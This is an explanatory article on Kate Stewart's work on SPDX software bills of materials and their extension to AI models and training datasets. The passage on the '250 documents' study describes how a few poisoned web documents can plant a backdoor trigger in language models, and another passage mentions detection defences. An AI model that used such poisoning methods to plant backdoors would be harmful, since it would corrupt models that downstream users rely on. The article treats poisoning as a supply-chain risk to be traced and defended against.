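# Kate Stewart on AI bills of materials, datasets and model provenance

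## Bills of materials and how Stewart came to AI (2009 to 2022)

Kate Stewart is vice president for dependable embedded systems at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects. She is also a founder of SPDX, an open standard for listing what a piece of software contains. Stewart argues that a product's supply chain now includes data as well as code, so anyone who lists the code should also list the AI models and the datasets used to train them.

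She still co-leads the SPDX technical committee, according to *Kate Stewart* (2026), her speaker page for FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels. Since joining the Linux Foundation in 2015, she has also launched Zephyr, a small operating system for embedded devices, and ELISA, a project on using Linux in machines that could injure someone if they fail. Her work on ELISA explains much of her interest in AI, because a self-driving car depends on its training data as well as its code.

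A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a software product's components and their relationships. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies call it a nested inventory, or list of ingredients.

In an invented example, a photo app includes a library called PicRead 2.1, which opens image files, and PicRead includes a compression library called Squash 1.4. An SBOM for the app lists all three with their versions and makers, and records that the app depends on PicRead and PicRead on Squash. It can also record their licences, which might be the MIT licence for PicRead, which lets a company reuse the code if it keeps the copyright notice, and the GPL for Squash, which requires a company that ships the code to offer the source. If someone later finds a security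 hole in Squash 1.4, the app's developers can check the SBOM and see that the app includes it. Without the SBOM, they may not know that Squash is in their product.

Stewart considers the relationships between components as important as their names. In *From Manager to Open Source Security Pioneer*, a 2025 podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), she complained that early SBOM work recognised only one kind of dependency, "includes". A program can contain its own copy of a library (static linking) or load whatever copy is on the machine (dynamic linking), and these carry different risks. The relationship between a model and its training data is another kind.

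### A licence problem at a chip maker

Stewart came to open source as a manager rather than a developer, first at Motorola and then at Freescale, the chip company that Motorola spun out. To sell a chip, Freescale had to supply software that ran on it: a bootloader, a Linux kernel, compilers and other packages. Open source was the easiest way to provide them, but before shipping the bundle, the company had to work out which licence covered each component and comply with its terms. Colleagues at MontaVista and Wind River, which sold Linux for embedded devices, were doing the same work. "We had no way of sharing it," Stewart told Petersson (2025), in *A deep dive into the SBOM format SPDX*.

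The checks took so long partly because developers copy source files from one project into another. Stewart, Odence and Rockett explained in *Software Package Data Exchange (SPDX™) Specification* in December 2010 that a package labelled with one licence can contain files under several. Someone therefore has to look at the files. If Stewart's team had already done that for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, Wind River gained nothing by doing it again.

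Stewart dates the SPDX effort to 2009. Phil Odence worked at Black Duck, a company that sold tools for managing open-source code. In *SPDX and LF's Open Compliance Program*, written under the name podence, he recalled meeting her that autumn at the LinuxCon conference, where she was looking for others with the same problem. According to SPDX's own timeline, drafting began in February 2010 under the name "Package Facts". Version 1.0 came out in August 2011, by which time the initials stood for Software Package Data Exchange.

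The 2010 SPDX beta recorded facts about a software package and each file in it. For the package, it gave a name, a download location, copyrights, the licences its makers declared and the licences a reviewer detected. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the contents, let the recipient check that the list still matched the software. The beta also recorded who had produced the list, when, and with which tools. Stewart and colleagues already called the result a "bill of materials" that could travel with the software through the supply chain. They limited SPDX to facts and left the legal conclusions to lawyers.

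The project also gave common licences standard short names. A group of lawyers reviews the list, and a developer can now put one line in a file instead of a long block of legal text. The bootloader U-Boot did this first, followed by the Linux kernel and Zephyr. Gary O'Neall, a consultant who audits software for company acquisitions and has written many of the SPDX tools, described the effect to Petersson. Packages from npm, the JavaScript registry, used to carry any string their developers typed in the licence field. The problem had to be fixed where people create the packages, and after npm's maintainers adopted SPDX expressions and began checking for them, O'Neall could read the field.

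The duplicated work continued even with standard names. A draft of the third version, *System Package Data Exchange (SPDX), v3.0*, from the standards consortium Object Management Group, still describes organisations around the world separately analysing the same open-source packages, with little infrastructure for sharing their findings.

### The same list for security

O'Neall remembers an early meeting at the University of Nebraska at Omaha where the SPDX group found that security professors wanted almost exactly the same data as the lawyers. The hard part of both jobs is finding out what the software depends on. Once a company knows that its app contains Squash 1.4, it can look it up in a licence database or a vulnerability database.

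Stewart had to make this case again when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set up working groups on SBOMs. By her account, the security specialists there said they did not like licensing. She told them they needed the same properties and should build on the existing format. She later co-led the NTIA group on formats and tools.

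Government demand then spurred SBOM adoption after years of persuasion had failed to. In May 2021 Executive Order 14028 called for SBOMs with the software that US agencies use, as OMG recounts, and ordered the Commerce Department to publish a list of their minimum contents. SPDX became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, that August. NTIA's minimum list omitted licences, but CISA's 2026 replacement includes them, which belatedly supports Stewart's view.

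An SBOM can also record what its producer does not know. O'Neall explained that SPDX has had two special values since version 1.0. "None" means the producer looked and there is nothing to report, for example no licence. "No assertion" means the producer does not know. Later versions let a producer say the same about the whole list, so that readers do not mistake a partial inventory for a complete one. The distinction matters a good deal for AI models, whose developers often say little about training data.

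When Petersson suggested that SPDX began with licence compliance, Stewart answered that the root was transparency, meaning understanding what you really have and how its parts interact. O'Neall preferred to say compliance in general. The early documents are closer to Petersson's version. The 2010 article gives the working group's goal as sharing copyright and licence information, and even Stewart and O'Neall (2024), in *SPDX from Software to Systems*, say that the format began as a way to give users of open-source software licensing information. Still, the 2010 article also mentions "other policy compliance", and nothing in the basic design (identify the component, say where it came from, say who checked) applies only to licences. Stewart's reading better explains what the format turned out to be good for than why companies paid people to build it. It does matter to her later argument, because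 if SPDX exists to show what a product contains, then adding datasets continues the original job.

### Why she trusts a record made during the build

Two SBOMs made in good faith for the same product can differ because their makers looked at it at different times. Stewart's SBOM Everywhere group at OpenSSF began sorting out the types of SBOM. CISA took up the idea and published the resulting paper, *Types of Software Bill of Material (SBOM) Documents*, on 21 April 2023 (CISA, 2023). Stewart usually explains five of the types, which are set out here with the strengths and limits given in the paper.

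| Type | What it draws on | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Source files and the dependencies they include | Can list code that never reaches the finished program |
| Build | What the build process uses to make the program | Can miss libraries that the program loads only when it runs |
| Deployed | The software and settings present on a particular system | May not reflect how the system behaves when running |
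| Runtime | Components and outside connections observed in a running system | Covers only what the system has done so far |
| Analysed | The finished program, which a tool examines afterwards | The tool may omit components or misidentify them |

CISA's sixth type, design, lists components that a team plans to use, some of which may not exist yet. SPDX 3 includes the definitions as a standard set of values, and MITRE's *Leveraging SBOMs Throughout the Enterprise SDLC* (2026) still uses the same six types.

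Stewart prefers the build record because code that nobody compiled into a product cannot make that product vulnerable. Suppose the photo app's developers switch off PicRead's support for an old image format, so the compiler skips the file that handles it, and a security hole then turns up in that file. A source SBOM lists the file and so raises a false alarm. A build SBOM that lists individual files leaves it out, so the developers don't have to investigate. Stewart points out that this level of detail matters because some build SBOMs list only components. One that lists only "PicRead 2.1" would raise the same false alarm.

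She described tools that examine software after it is built as "guessing". O'Neall gave Petersson an example from his own work for the Linux Foundation, which was preparing fuller SBOMs for about 250 of its projects by scanning their files. A project's file may contain an instruction to fetch the latest version of a library. The scan finds the instruction but can't show which version was the latest when the program was built. The build system could have recorded that version. O'Neall thought his scans were as good as many SBOMs he had seen, but he still told project teams that they could do better themselves.

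Stewart wants builds to generate SBOMs automatically, so that nobody has to reconstruct an inventory in a hurry when a customer or regulator asks. In Zephyr, a small change of settings makes each build produce three SBOMs: one for Zephyr's source files, one for the application's, and one for the build, which links to the other two and shows which files went into the result. Yocto, a project for assembling custom Linux systems, also generates its records from the build.

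CISA notes that the build SBOMs Stewart prefers may require a team to change its build process, and may name the wrong version of a library that the system replaces later. Analysis, unlike a build record, gives an outsider some way to check the producer's account. It may also be the only option for old firmware whose build system has disappeared. Stewart grants that guessing is right when nothing better exists. She also says the first thing to ask about any SBOM is how well its producer understood the data and how far they can be trusted with it. That question is harder to answer for AI, because the developer is often the only party who saw what data went into training.

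### Bennet's suggestion and a new name

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is an SBOM extended to record models, datasets and how developers trained the models. Governments tend to say "SBOM for AI", as the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI does in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

Stewart credits the idea of an AI BOM to Karen Bennet, who was her boss at IBM in the 1990s and now co-chairs the SPDX work on AI and datasets. At FOSDEM in early 2026, Stewart recalled that about five years earlier Bennet had told her they were going to need one. Stewart agreed at once, because somebody would have to start tracking data.

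That fits the account in Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), which Stewart and Bennet co-wrote. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* dates the formation of the SPDX community's AI working group to 2021, while a slide of SPDX milestones gives May 2022. The two dates probably mark different events. The group began with weekly one-hour video calls, and members joined by invitation or word of mouth. It has recorded its meetings and archived them publicly since April 2022, and it opened a public mailing list on 7 June that year. May 2022 falls between the two, so the slide may mark when the group went public.

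The group first had to find out whether existing SBOMs could describe an AI system well enough for an auditor, a regulator or a licensing lawyer. Rajbahadur and colleagues conclude that they could not, because the formats had no adequate way to describe a dataset, a trained model or a fine-tuned version of one (a version trained further for a particular use). Developers published model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. But a model card typically describes the model without the software around it, and the model is usually a small part of the system. The group therefore extended SPDX so that one record could connect an application to its model and the model to its data. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, included the new fields.

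The same release changed what SPDX stands for, from Software Package Data Exchange to System Package Data Exchange. Stewart told OpenSSF that data and models had become part of the transparency people would need, above all for safety. But AI was only one reason for the change. In their 2024 account, Stewart and O'Neall also listed services and hardware among the things SPDX was expanding to describe, and export rules and product safety among its uses. Bob Martin of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, said in the Linux Foundation's *SPDX 3.0 Revolutionizes Software Management in Systems with Enhanced Functionality* (2024) that the community had turned a bill of materials for software into one for many kinds of system-level items.

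## Writing the AI and Dataset profiles (2022 to 2024)

In early 2022 the SPDX AI working group began listing everything an AI BOM might need to record. That July it started comparing the list with documents AI developers already wrote: model cards, datasheets (which describe a dataset's origin, contents and suitable uses) and factsheets (in which a supplier declares how it built and tested an AI service). Rajbahadur and colleagues recount that the group took fields from all three but decided that none could serve as a bill of materials.

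### What model cards leave out

A model card usually leaves out the software around the model, such as the applications that contain it and the libraries that run it. Datasheets have the same gap, so someone who finds a fault in a dataset can't use its datasheet to find the products that depend on that dataset. At Open Source Summit Europe in September 2023, Gopi Krishnan Rajbahadur, a software engineering researcher at Queen's University in Canada, and King Gao spoke on why model cards and datasheets are not enough, according to the SPDX AI Working Group's *Publications* page.

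Making the same information machine-readable would not connect it to the software supply chain. Rajbahadur and colleagues object that Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, is also separate from that supply chain.

They also point out that more than 60% of models and 70% of datasets on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing them, lack a complete card. That is a weaker argument for a new format, because a developer who leaves a model card half empty can do the same with an AI BOM. The old documents also remain useful, since a page of prose is a good place to explain when and why a model fails, and an SPDX record can link to it.

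### Elements, relationships and profiles

SPDX 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, builds every record from elements and relationships. An element can be a package, a dataset, a person or a company, and it has its own identifier so that other records can refer to it. A relationship is a typed link from one element to another. Together they form a knowledge graph, a database that a program can search by following the links.

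SPDX's *RelationshipType* page defines 59 types of relationship. They include separate types for static and dynamic linking, the distinction Stewart had missed in early SBOM work. Each name should complete a sentence that runs from the first element to the second, such as "a model is trainedOn a dataset", so that readers can tell the direction.

Profiles add fields for particular purposes. SPDX's *Conformance* page lists nine, of which only the Core profile is mandatory, so a company that ships no AI can ignore the AI and Dataset profiles. A university that publishes a dataset can use the Dataset profile without describing any model. Both profiles build on the existing software package, so a model or dataset gets a name, version, supplier and hash, just as a library does.

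In October 2024, the Linux Foundation published the group's guide to all this, a 71-page white paper by Karen Bennet, Rajbahadur, Arthit Suriyawongkul and Stewart. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (Bennet, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) extends the SBOM beyond the usual libraries and licences to algorithms, data collection methods and compliance with standards.

### A support assistant in SPDX

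Suppose a software company called Larkfield downloads Heron, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). Heron's developer has never said what data it trained the model on. Larkfield fine-tunes Heron on 40,000 of its own customer support conversations, names the result Heron-Support, and ships it inside an application called DeskHelp.

In SPDX, DeskHelp is an ordinary software package. Heron and Heron-Support are AI packages, and the conversations are a dataset package. Larkfield could link them like this:

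| From | Relationship | To |
|---|---|---|
| DeskHelp | contains | Heron-Support |
| DeskHelp | dependsOn | The library that runs the model |
| Heron-Support | descendantOf | Heron |
| Heron-Support | trainedOn | The 40,000 support conversations |
| Heron-Support | testedOn | 2,000 conversations kept out of training |
| Heron | trainedOn | Unknown |

Another company might reasonably record some of these links differently. SPDX 3.0 has no relationship that means "fine-tuned from", so "descendantOf" is the closest fit, or "ancestorOf" for the same link in the other direction. A model inside an application can be linked with "contains" or with "hasDataFile", whose definition gives an AI model file as an example. If DeskHelp called a model on someone else's server, "dependsOn" would fit better. A search tool that looks for only one of these relationships will miss products recorded with the others.

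### What the fields record

The links show which data went into which model, and the fields describe the data and the models. The next table lists the main fields by purpose, with entries that Larkfield might make for its conversations and for Heron-Support.

| Purpose | Field | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | originatedBy | Larkfield |
| Collection | dataCollectionProcess | Exported from the support system, January to June |
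| Preprocessing | dataPreprocessing | Removed duplicates and email signatures |
| Anonymisation | anonymizationMethodUsed | Replaced names and account numbers with placeholders |
| Sensitive personal information | hasSensitivePersonalInformation | Yes: some customers mention their health |
| Known bias in the data | knownBias | Nearly all the conversations are in English |
| Training settings | hyperparameter | Three passes through the data |
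| Test results | metric | 91% of answers correct |
| Limitations of the model | limitation | Unreliable on refund disputes |
| Energy use | energyConsumption | 120 kilowatt-hours for fine-tuning |

The first six fields belong to the dataset and the last four to the model. Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses for training, such as the number of passes through the data. The AI profile has its own field for whether a model uses sensitive personal information, and another for a metric's threshold. In DeskHelp, the threshold might be the confidence score below which the assistant hands a customer to a person. Energy use has separate entries for training, fine-tuning and running the model, so Larkfield can report the energy it used for fine-tuning without knowing how much was used to train Heron.

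Of the fields in the table, SPDX requires only originatedBy. The full list of required fields is short:

- For a model: its supplier, release time, version, download location and primary purpose.
- For a dataset: its originator, the time someone built it, its release time, download location, primary purpose and type of data.

Even the type of data can be "noAssertion", which SPDX's *DatasetType* page defines as "data type is not known".

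The rules for licences are stricter. SPDX's *AI* page requires every model to have exactly one link to a declared licence and exactly one to a concluded licence. The declared licence is the one found in the package, and the concluded licence is the one the record's author decides applies. SPDX's *Dataset* page sets the same rule for datasets. Neither page requires a "trainedOn" link, so a record can conform to the AI profile without mentioning any training data. This is unsurprising, since SPDX grew out of licence compliance, but a buyer who wants to know about training data has to ask for it specifically as well as asking for a conforming SPDX record.

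The SPDX AI Working Group's website gives a "minimal example" of a record for a program that classifies the sentiment of text. The record lists a version, a download location, a test score and an energy figure, but no training data or licence links. It is a useful guide to the notation, but Larkfield couldn't copy it and expect to conform.

Many of the new fields also depend on information that only the developer has. SPDX's *Overview* page still excludes from the standard's scope anything nobody could learn by inspecting the package. That makes sense for a library, whose files a reviewer can scan for licences, but not for a model. Heron's files don't show how its developer collected the data or how much electricity the training used. If the developer does not supply these facts, Larkfield has to omit them or record them as unknown.

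### Marking a training set as unknown

The "no assertion" value works for relationships as well as licences. SPDX version 2 lets an author use it as the target of a relationship. Version 3 has an element for this, NoAssertionElement. In code from the Yocto Project, it stands for a set of elements whose identity is unknown. Larkfield records that Heron is trainedOn this element. Larkfield should not use NoneElement, which would mean that Heron had no training data.

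Developers often disclose only part of their data. To allow for this, SPDX (2024), the specification for version 3.0.1, gives each relationship an optional "completeness" value, which can be complete, incomplete or no assertion. If Heron's developer named only an encyclopedia and a collection of public code, Larkfield would link Heron to those two datasets and mark the relationship incomplete. Larkfield can mark the link from Heron-Support to its own conversations complete because it ran the fine-tuning itself.

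"No assertion" doesn't show why the information is missing. Heron's developer may have refused to disclose it, or nobody at Larkfield may have asked. Larkfield can add a comment to say which, but a program can't reliably sort thousands of free-text comments. A customer who wants to pressure secretive developers would need to know which reason applies.

### From a faulty dataset to the products

Now suppose that the anonymisation failed, and Larkfield finds customers' card numbers in the support conversations. It needs to know which products to withdraw. A query starts at the dataset and follows the links backwards:

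1. Find every model with a "trainedOn" link to the conversations. This gives Heron-Support.
2. Find every model that descends from those. Larkfield may have made a smaller version of Heron-Support for phones.
3. Find every application that contains or depends on any of these models. This gives DeskHelp and, say, a phone app.
4. Find every larger product that includes those applications, and repeat until nothing new turns up.

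Because each element has a version and a supplier, Larkfield can use the result to identify which releases to withdraw. A model card for Heron-Support would at best have covered the first step.

The query fails if the fault lies in data that nobody disclosed. Suppose a public collection of web pages turns out to contain stolen medical records, and Heron's developer used it without saying so. A search that starts from the collection finds no link to Heron, so it misses DeskHelp. Larkfield can still search for every product containing a model with unknown training data. That won't show whether DeskHelp is affected, only that Larkfield can't rule it out.

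Searching across companies is harder, because their records have to refer to the same thing in the same way. SPDX lets Larkfield's document point to an element in someone else's document and give its location. If Heron's developer publishes an SPDX record, every company that uses Heron can point to that one entry. Otherwise, each company has to create its own entry with its own identifier, and a tool must then work out that the entries all refer to the same model, perhaps by comparing file hashes.

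### From 103 fields to a short list

Rajbahadur and colleagues report that by May 2024 the group had held 82 meetings with 92 different participants, but only 20 of those people attended more than six. Some left when their employers' priorities changed, and unfinished tasks held up the work. The group responded by giving a rotating core of members the authority to make decisions. Stewart was one of many contributors. Bennet co-chaired the work and Rajbahadur presented it at conferences. Suriyawongkul, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, compared the fields with the information the EU's AI Act requires, and spoke about it at a summit on the day SPDX 3.0 came out.

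The members considered 103 candidate fields. They included a field only if it was relevant to an AI BOM, it could be represented, and they agreed it was necessary. They ended with 20 fields for AI and 18 for datasets.

Rajbahadur and colleagues give the total as 36 new fields, although the counts for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38. Five of the fields in each profile come from the Core and Software profiles, which leaves 28 that are specific to AI and datasets. Three of the borrowed fields (release time, download location and primary purpose) appear in both profiles, and counting those once gives 35. None of these counts is 36, so it is safer to quote the figure for each profile than the total.

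At Open Source Summit Japan in 2022, people outside the group persuaded its members that tracking the history of models and data separately would make the standard harder to adopt. The members merged the two into one field, dataCollectionProcess. This gives developers less to fill in, but a description in one field is harder to search than a chain of links. The finished standard mainly uses "trainedOn" and "descendantOf" to trace where a model came from.

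At Open Source Summit North America in 2023, someone asked during a panel whether a program could query fields such as energy use and metrics, which held free text at the time. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which appears to describe an earlier draft, lists energy use as a plain string. A program could not have compared the entries if one developer had written "about 4 MWh" and another "low".

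The group replaced the text with structured entries. The SPDX AI Working Group's sample lists the energy for running the model as a number, 0.0000036, and lists the unit, kilowatt-hours, separately. A metric is now a name and a value, such as "f1" (a common measure of a classifier's accuracy) and 0.4669192. The change helps less with metrics than with energy, because developers can still choose their own names for metrics, so a search for "f1" may miss a model whose developer wrote "F1 score". Also, two scores are comparable only if they come from the same test.

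The OpenChain project, which works on open-source licence compliance, prompted another addition, a field for standards that a model or dataset already meets. Auditors often need this information. From 8 May 2023, the group released two drafts for public review. Members and outsiders proposed 20 changes to the AI and Dataset profiles, and the group accepted 16.

### One field for bias

In its early drafts, the group tried to capture every detail of an AI system, and practitioners kept objecting. Most organisations don't keep records that detailed. A full AI BOM for a self-driving car could run to several gigabytes, and the sources of even ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two of the best-known image datasets, are not fully disclosed. Rajbahadur and colleagues concluded that nobody would use a standard that required information nobody had. They chose a few required fields that developers could fill in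 easily and left more ambitious ones for later versions.

For example, the group created a single field, knownBias, rather than separate fields for bias by language, age, sex, region, income and so on. The field is for biases that someone has already documented, so Larkfield can write that its conversations are nearly all in English without having to investigate every other way its customers might be unrepresentative.

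But an empty knownBias field is ambiguous. Larkfield may have checked the data carefully and found nothing, or it may never have looked. The field has no equivalent of "none" and "no assertion", so developers who want to show that they checked have to write out what they did. The profile still allows them to leave the field blank without checking anything.

The group was probably right to keep the required list short in the first version. Evidence from Hugging Face shows that developers leave long forms unfinished. A long compulsory questionnaire would also have produced many guesses, and a false "no known bias" is worse than a blank. But the evidence doesn't show that developers will fill in a shorter list of optional fields, and most of what an auditor would want to know about a model, including its training data, is optional in SPDX 3.0.

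## The case she makes for tracking training data (2024 to 2025)

SPDX 3.0 lets developers leave out their training data, so Stewart still had to persuade them to record it. In May 2024, a month after the release, she told the technology news site TFiR that the supply chain "isn't just software and hardware anymore, it's now realistically data". She wanted the records for risk analysis, which means working out whether a system is safe and secure and whether its licences will cause trouble.

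She made the rest of her case over the next year, in podcasts and conference talks. On 29 October 2024 she and Rajbahadur spoke in Tokyo at the Open Source Summit. In their abstract, Rajbahadur and Stewart (2024) presented AI BOMs as a way to comply with new AI rules. They also admitted that adoption had been slow and that many AI BOMs were incomplete or inaccurate, and blamed gaps in developers' knowledge and the complexity of AI systems. SPDX's *Implementing an AI BOM* (2024), which announced the group's white paper that November, repeated this almost word for word, within seven months of the standard's release.

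### Data as a dependency

Stewart told Petersson in January 2025 that datasets go into training a self-driving car just as code goes into building an application. Both are therefore dependencies. She included validation and test data. Test data affects what people believe about a model, though not how the model behaves. If Larkfield had accidentally trained Heron-Support on its 2,000 test conversations, the score of 91% would mean very little.

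Bad data can damage a model. In the podcast she recorded with OpenSSF in April 2025, Stewart warned of "poison data sets all over the place". Poisoning a dataset means planting material in it that changes how a model behaves. She also mentioned developers who had "not weighted things properly". She didn't elaborate, but she probably meant the balance between different kinds of data. Suppose Larkfield trains one version of Heron-Support mostly on billing questions and another mostly on technical faults, drawing both from the same 40,000 conversations. The two versions will behave differently, but their "trainedOn" links will be identical. Larkfield would have to record the mix somewhere else, perhaps among the training settings.

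A poisoned dataset is much like the security hole in Squash 1.4, since one flaw reaches every product further down the chain, but it is harder to repair. Squash's developers can correct a few lines of code and release version 1.5. A model that has learned from poisoned web pages may need to be trained again from scratch, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026).

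Stewart told OpenSSF that people investigating "what went wrong" would need to look at the datasets and the training. By then it may be too late to start a record, because the engineers who chose the data may have left or the web pages may have changed. She prefers build SBOMs partly for the same reason.

A record is still only as reliable as its producer's knowledge, and in the same podcast Stewart worried about "someone just filling in the fields and not really understanding". Other people can add to a record from a source they trust. Larkfield knows its own support conversations, so it can describe them well. But if a customer insists on an entry for Heron's training data, a Larkfield employee might type "public web text" because most language models use it. The record would then look more complete but be less reliable than one with that entry marked "unknown". Inaccuracy is therefore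 worse than incompleteness, the other fault that Stewart and Rajbahadur described in Tokyo, provided that authors mark the gaps.

On 28 April 2025 Stewart gave a keynote in Ottawa at MSR, a conference for researchers who study software by analysing the records its developers leave behind. In the abstract for *Mining BOMs for Improving Supply Chain Efficiency & Resilience* (2025), she noted that manufacturers have used bills of materials for physical products for decades. She argued that these should now cover software and data too, because modern systems, including AI, rely so heavily on both. She also pointed out that if the practice succeeds, it will produce a large number of records that someone has to keep up to date and extract useful answers from.

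### Are datasets like source code?

Stewart made the argument most boldly in a conversation with Anchore, which sells SBOM software and has a commercial interest in longer SBOMs. "Source code is to build artifacts as data sets are to AI models," she said, according to Anchore's undated write-up. A build artifact is the finished program that a compiler makes from source code. She added that datasets are "really what's biasing the behavior" and that nobody can build trust in a model without knowing which datasets its developers used.

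The comparison works well in one respect, because in both cases the input shapes the result and is hard to recover from it. A compiled program is difficult to read without its source code, and Heron is a file of numbers that doesn't list the web pages its developer used to train it.

Outsiders can learn less about a poisoned model when they don't have its training data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes two defences for models that summarise documents. The first searches the training data for the examples that influenced the model most. The second needs only the model and tests its behaviour, for example by making small changes to a document's opening sentences and checking whether the summary becomes unusually bad. This test can suggest that someone has poisoned the model, but it doesn't identify the documents responsible.

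The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that equating training data with source code is a misunderstanding. Its example is the Linux kernel. People write the kernel's source code, other people can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the program from it. A large language model, by contrast, acquires its abilities during training, often in ways that nobody can predict or explain, and even its creators struggle to repeat the process exactly.

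Mark Collier, an open-source executive who took part in the Initiative's work on AI, described changing his mind about this in All Things Open's *The Open Source AI definition*. He first thought data was a kind of source, but came to think the analogy "starts to fall apart the closer you look", partly because source code gives explicit instructions while data influences a model through patterns. He also pointed to the enormous cost of retraining a leading model.

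That cost matters for Stewart's purpose, because rebuilding is a way to check a record. If PicRead's developers publish source code and say they built a program from it, a suspicious customer can compile the code and compare the result with the program. Larkfield can't do the same with Heron. Even if Heron's developer released all the data, repeating the training would be very expensive, and a small difference in the result would prove nothing. Larkfield would have to take the developer's word for the "trainedOn" link.

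Data is also only part of what makes a model. When the Open Source Initiative asked volunteers what people need to modify an AI system, they rated the code for training and for processing data above access to the data itself. Larkfield, for example, could change Heron without seeing any of the original training data, by fine-tuning the finished model on support conversations. Programmers usually need the source code to change a compiled program, and Heron's parameters partly filled that role for Larkfield.

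None of this defeats Stewart's argument, because a bill of materials needs only the weaker claim that data affects a model's behaviour enough to be listed. But her comparison with source code encourages people to expect too much of the list. Readers can inspect a program by reading its source code, but if they have only a dataset's name, they still have to inspect the data, which is harder than identifying it.

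### The 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed how little bad data an attacker needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of four sizes on text that included a few poisoned documents. The documents gave each model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which in this case made the model produce gibberish.

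One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, a larger collection gives an attacker more places to put them. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish such text online.

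The study supports Stewart's claim that data can carry something like a vulnerability. It also shows how little one can learn about a collection from its name. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Reading that model's full training text at 250 words a minute, without stopping, would take about 1,500 years.

If one version of Heron were trained on a clean collection of web pages and another on the same collection plus 250 poisoned documents, their AI BOMs could list the same dataset name, supplier and collection method. The hashes would differ, so a check against the supplier's original hash would detect a change made after the supplier published it. But if the poisoned documents were already on the web when the supplier gathered the pages, the published hash would be of the poisoned collection, and the check would find no difference.

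Stewart could fairly answer that SBOMs don't find security holes either. Someone else finds the hole in Squash 1.4, and SBOMs show which products contain that version. Similarly, once someone discovers the 250 documents and announces which collection they are in, every developer who recorded that collection in an AI BOM would know to check.

This works less well for web text because so many models use the same sources. An alert about Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, could match a large share of language models. Developers also filter web pages heavily before training, so two companies that start with the same archive may keep different parts of it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces a method for measuring whether planted text gets through crawling, extraction and filtering into the training data. To narrow down an alert, a developer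 would need to have recorded the archive's exact version and the filters used, as well as the archive's name. SPDX has fields for the version and the filters, but developers often know these only roughly or keep them secret.

The record is more useful for a small dataset that a company controls. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage, even with a hundred times as much clean data. Larkfield should therefore worry about its 40,000 support conversations, since customers wrote much of the text. But it can search them, remove the suspicious ones and repeat the fine-tuning at modest cost, and its AI BOM would identify the models to replace.

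The researchers did not test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that companies usually give a model before release, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The study is good evidence that a few documents can create a backdoor, but it doesn't show that any product on sale has been compromised in this way.

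### What firms will not reveal

In January 2025, Petersson raised the objection that AI companies have strong financial reasons to hide their training data. Stewart replied that "you need to know what you've got internally", even if you don't show it to outsiders.

Petersson said he had instead meant that the companies know very well what is in their data and would be in trouble if they disclosed it. Stewart agreed that this "certainly happens" and returned to the need for records that people can query. She did not say how to make a reluctant company disclose anything.

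Her reply is still better than it may sound, because a company can know roughly what data it used without being able to answer precise questions about it. Larkfield's engineers know they trained Heron-Support on customer conversations. When card numbers turn up in those conversations, the engineers need to know which versions of which models were trained on them, and the person who trained the phone version may have left. With a structured record, they can look this up, even if nobody outside Larkfield sees the record.

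SPDX 3 suits this kind of private use. Stewart told Petersson that the large companies she worked with about five years earlier were putting SPDX records into their own databases. The new design lets them store everything as a knowledge graph and export part of it, such as the SBOM for one product on one date. Larkfield could keep the full history of its data and send customers a shorter version, with the "trainedOn" relationship marked incomplete.

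O'Neall was warier of treating SPDX as a design for internal databases, calling it an interchange standard for data that one system sends to another. Stewart thought it served both purposes and said they were "threading a line". O'Neall's point complicates her answer on secrecy. A company that never shares its records of training data could store them in any format, so the case for keeping good internal records doesn't by itself justify a common standard. The standard is useful when Larkfield can combine Heron's record with its own, which requires Heron's developer to publish something.

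A company that expects lawsuits over its data may be reluctant to keep a list of that data, because a court could order it to hand the list over. Stewart's reply assumes that the company wants to know what is in its data.

The reply also doesn't help outsiders who want to check. A hospital considering DeskHelp can't tell whether Heron's training data included stolen medical records, and an author can't tell whether it included her books. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores the developers of large AI models out of 100 for transparency, the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. An average of 40 is low, though part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions about data and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

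Companies have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Stewart told Petersson that suppliers can attest to an SBOM, which means formally stating that it is accurate, for example when they give it to a government. This gives the government someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't let anyone else verify the contents. Later in the conversation, she said that "someone needs to know" what software is in a nuclear power plant, even if the public doesn't. For training data, a company could similarly show a full AI BOM to a regulator or an independent auditor under a duty of confidence. That would answer Petersson more fully than Stewart's first reply did, although the auditor would need access to the data as well as the AI BOM.

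### What "open source AI" requires

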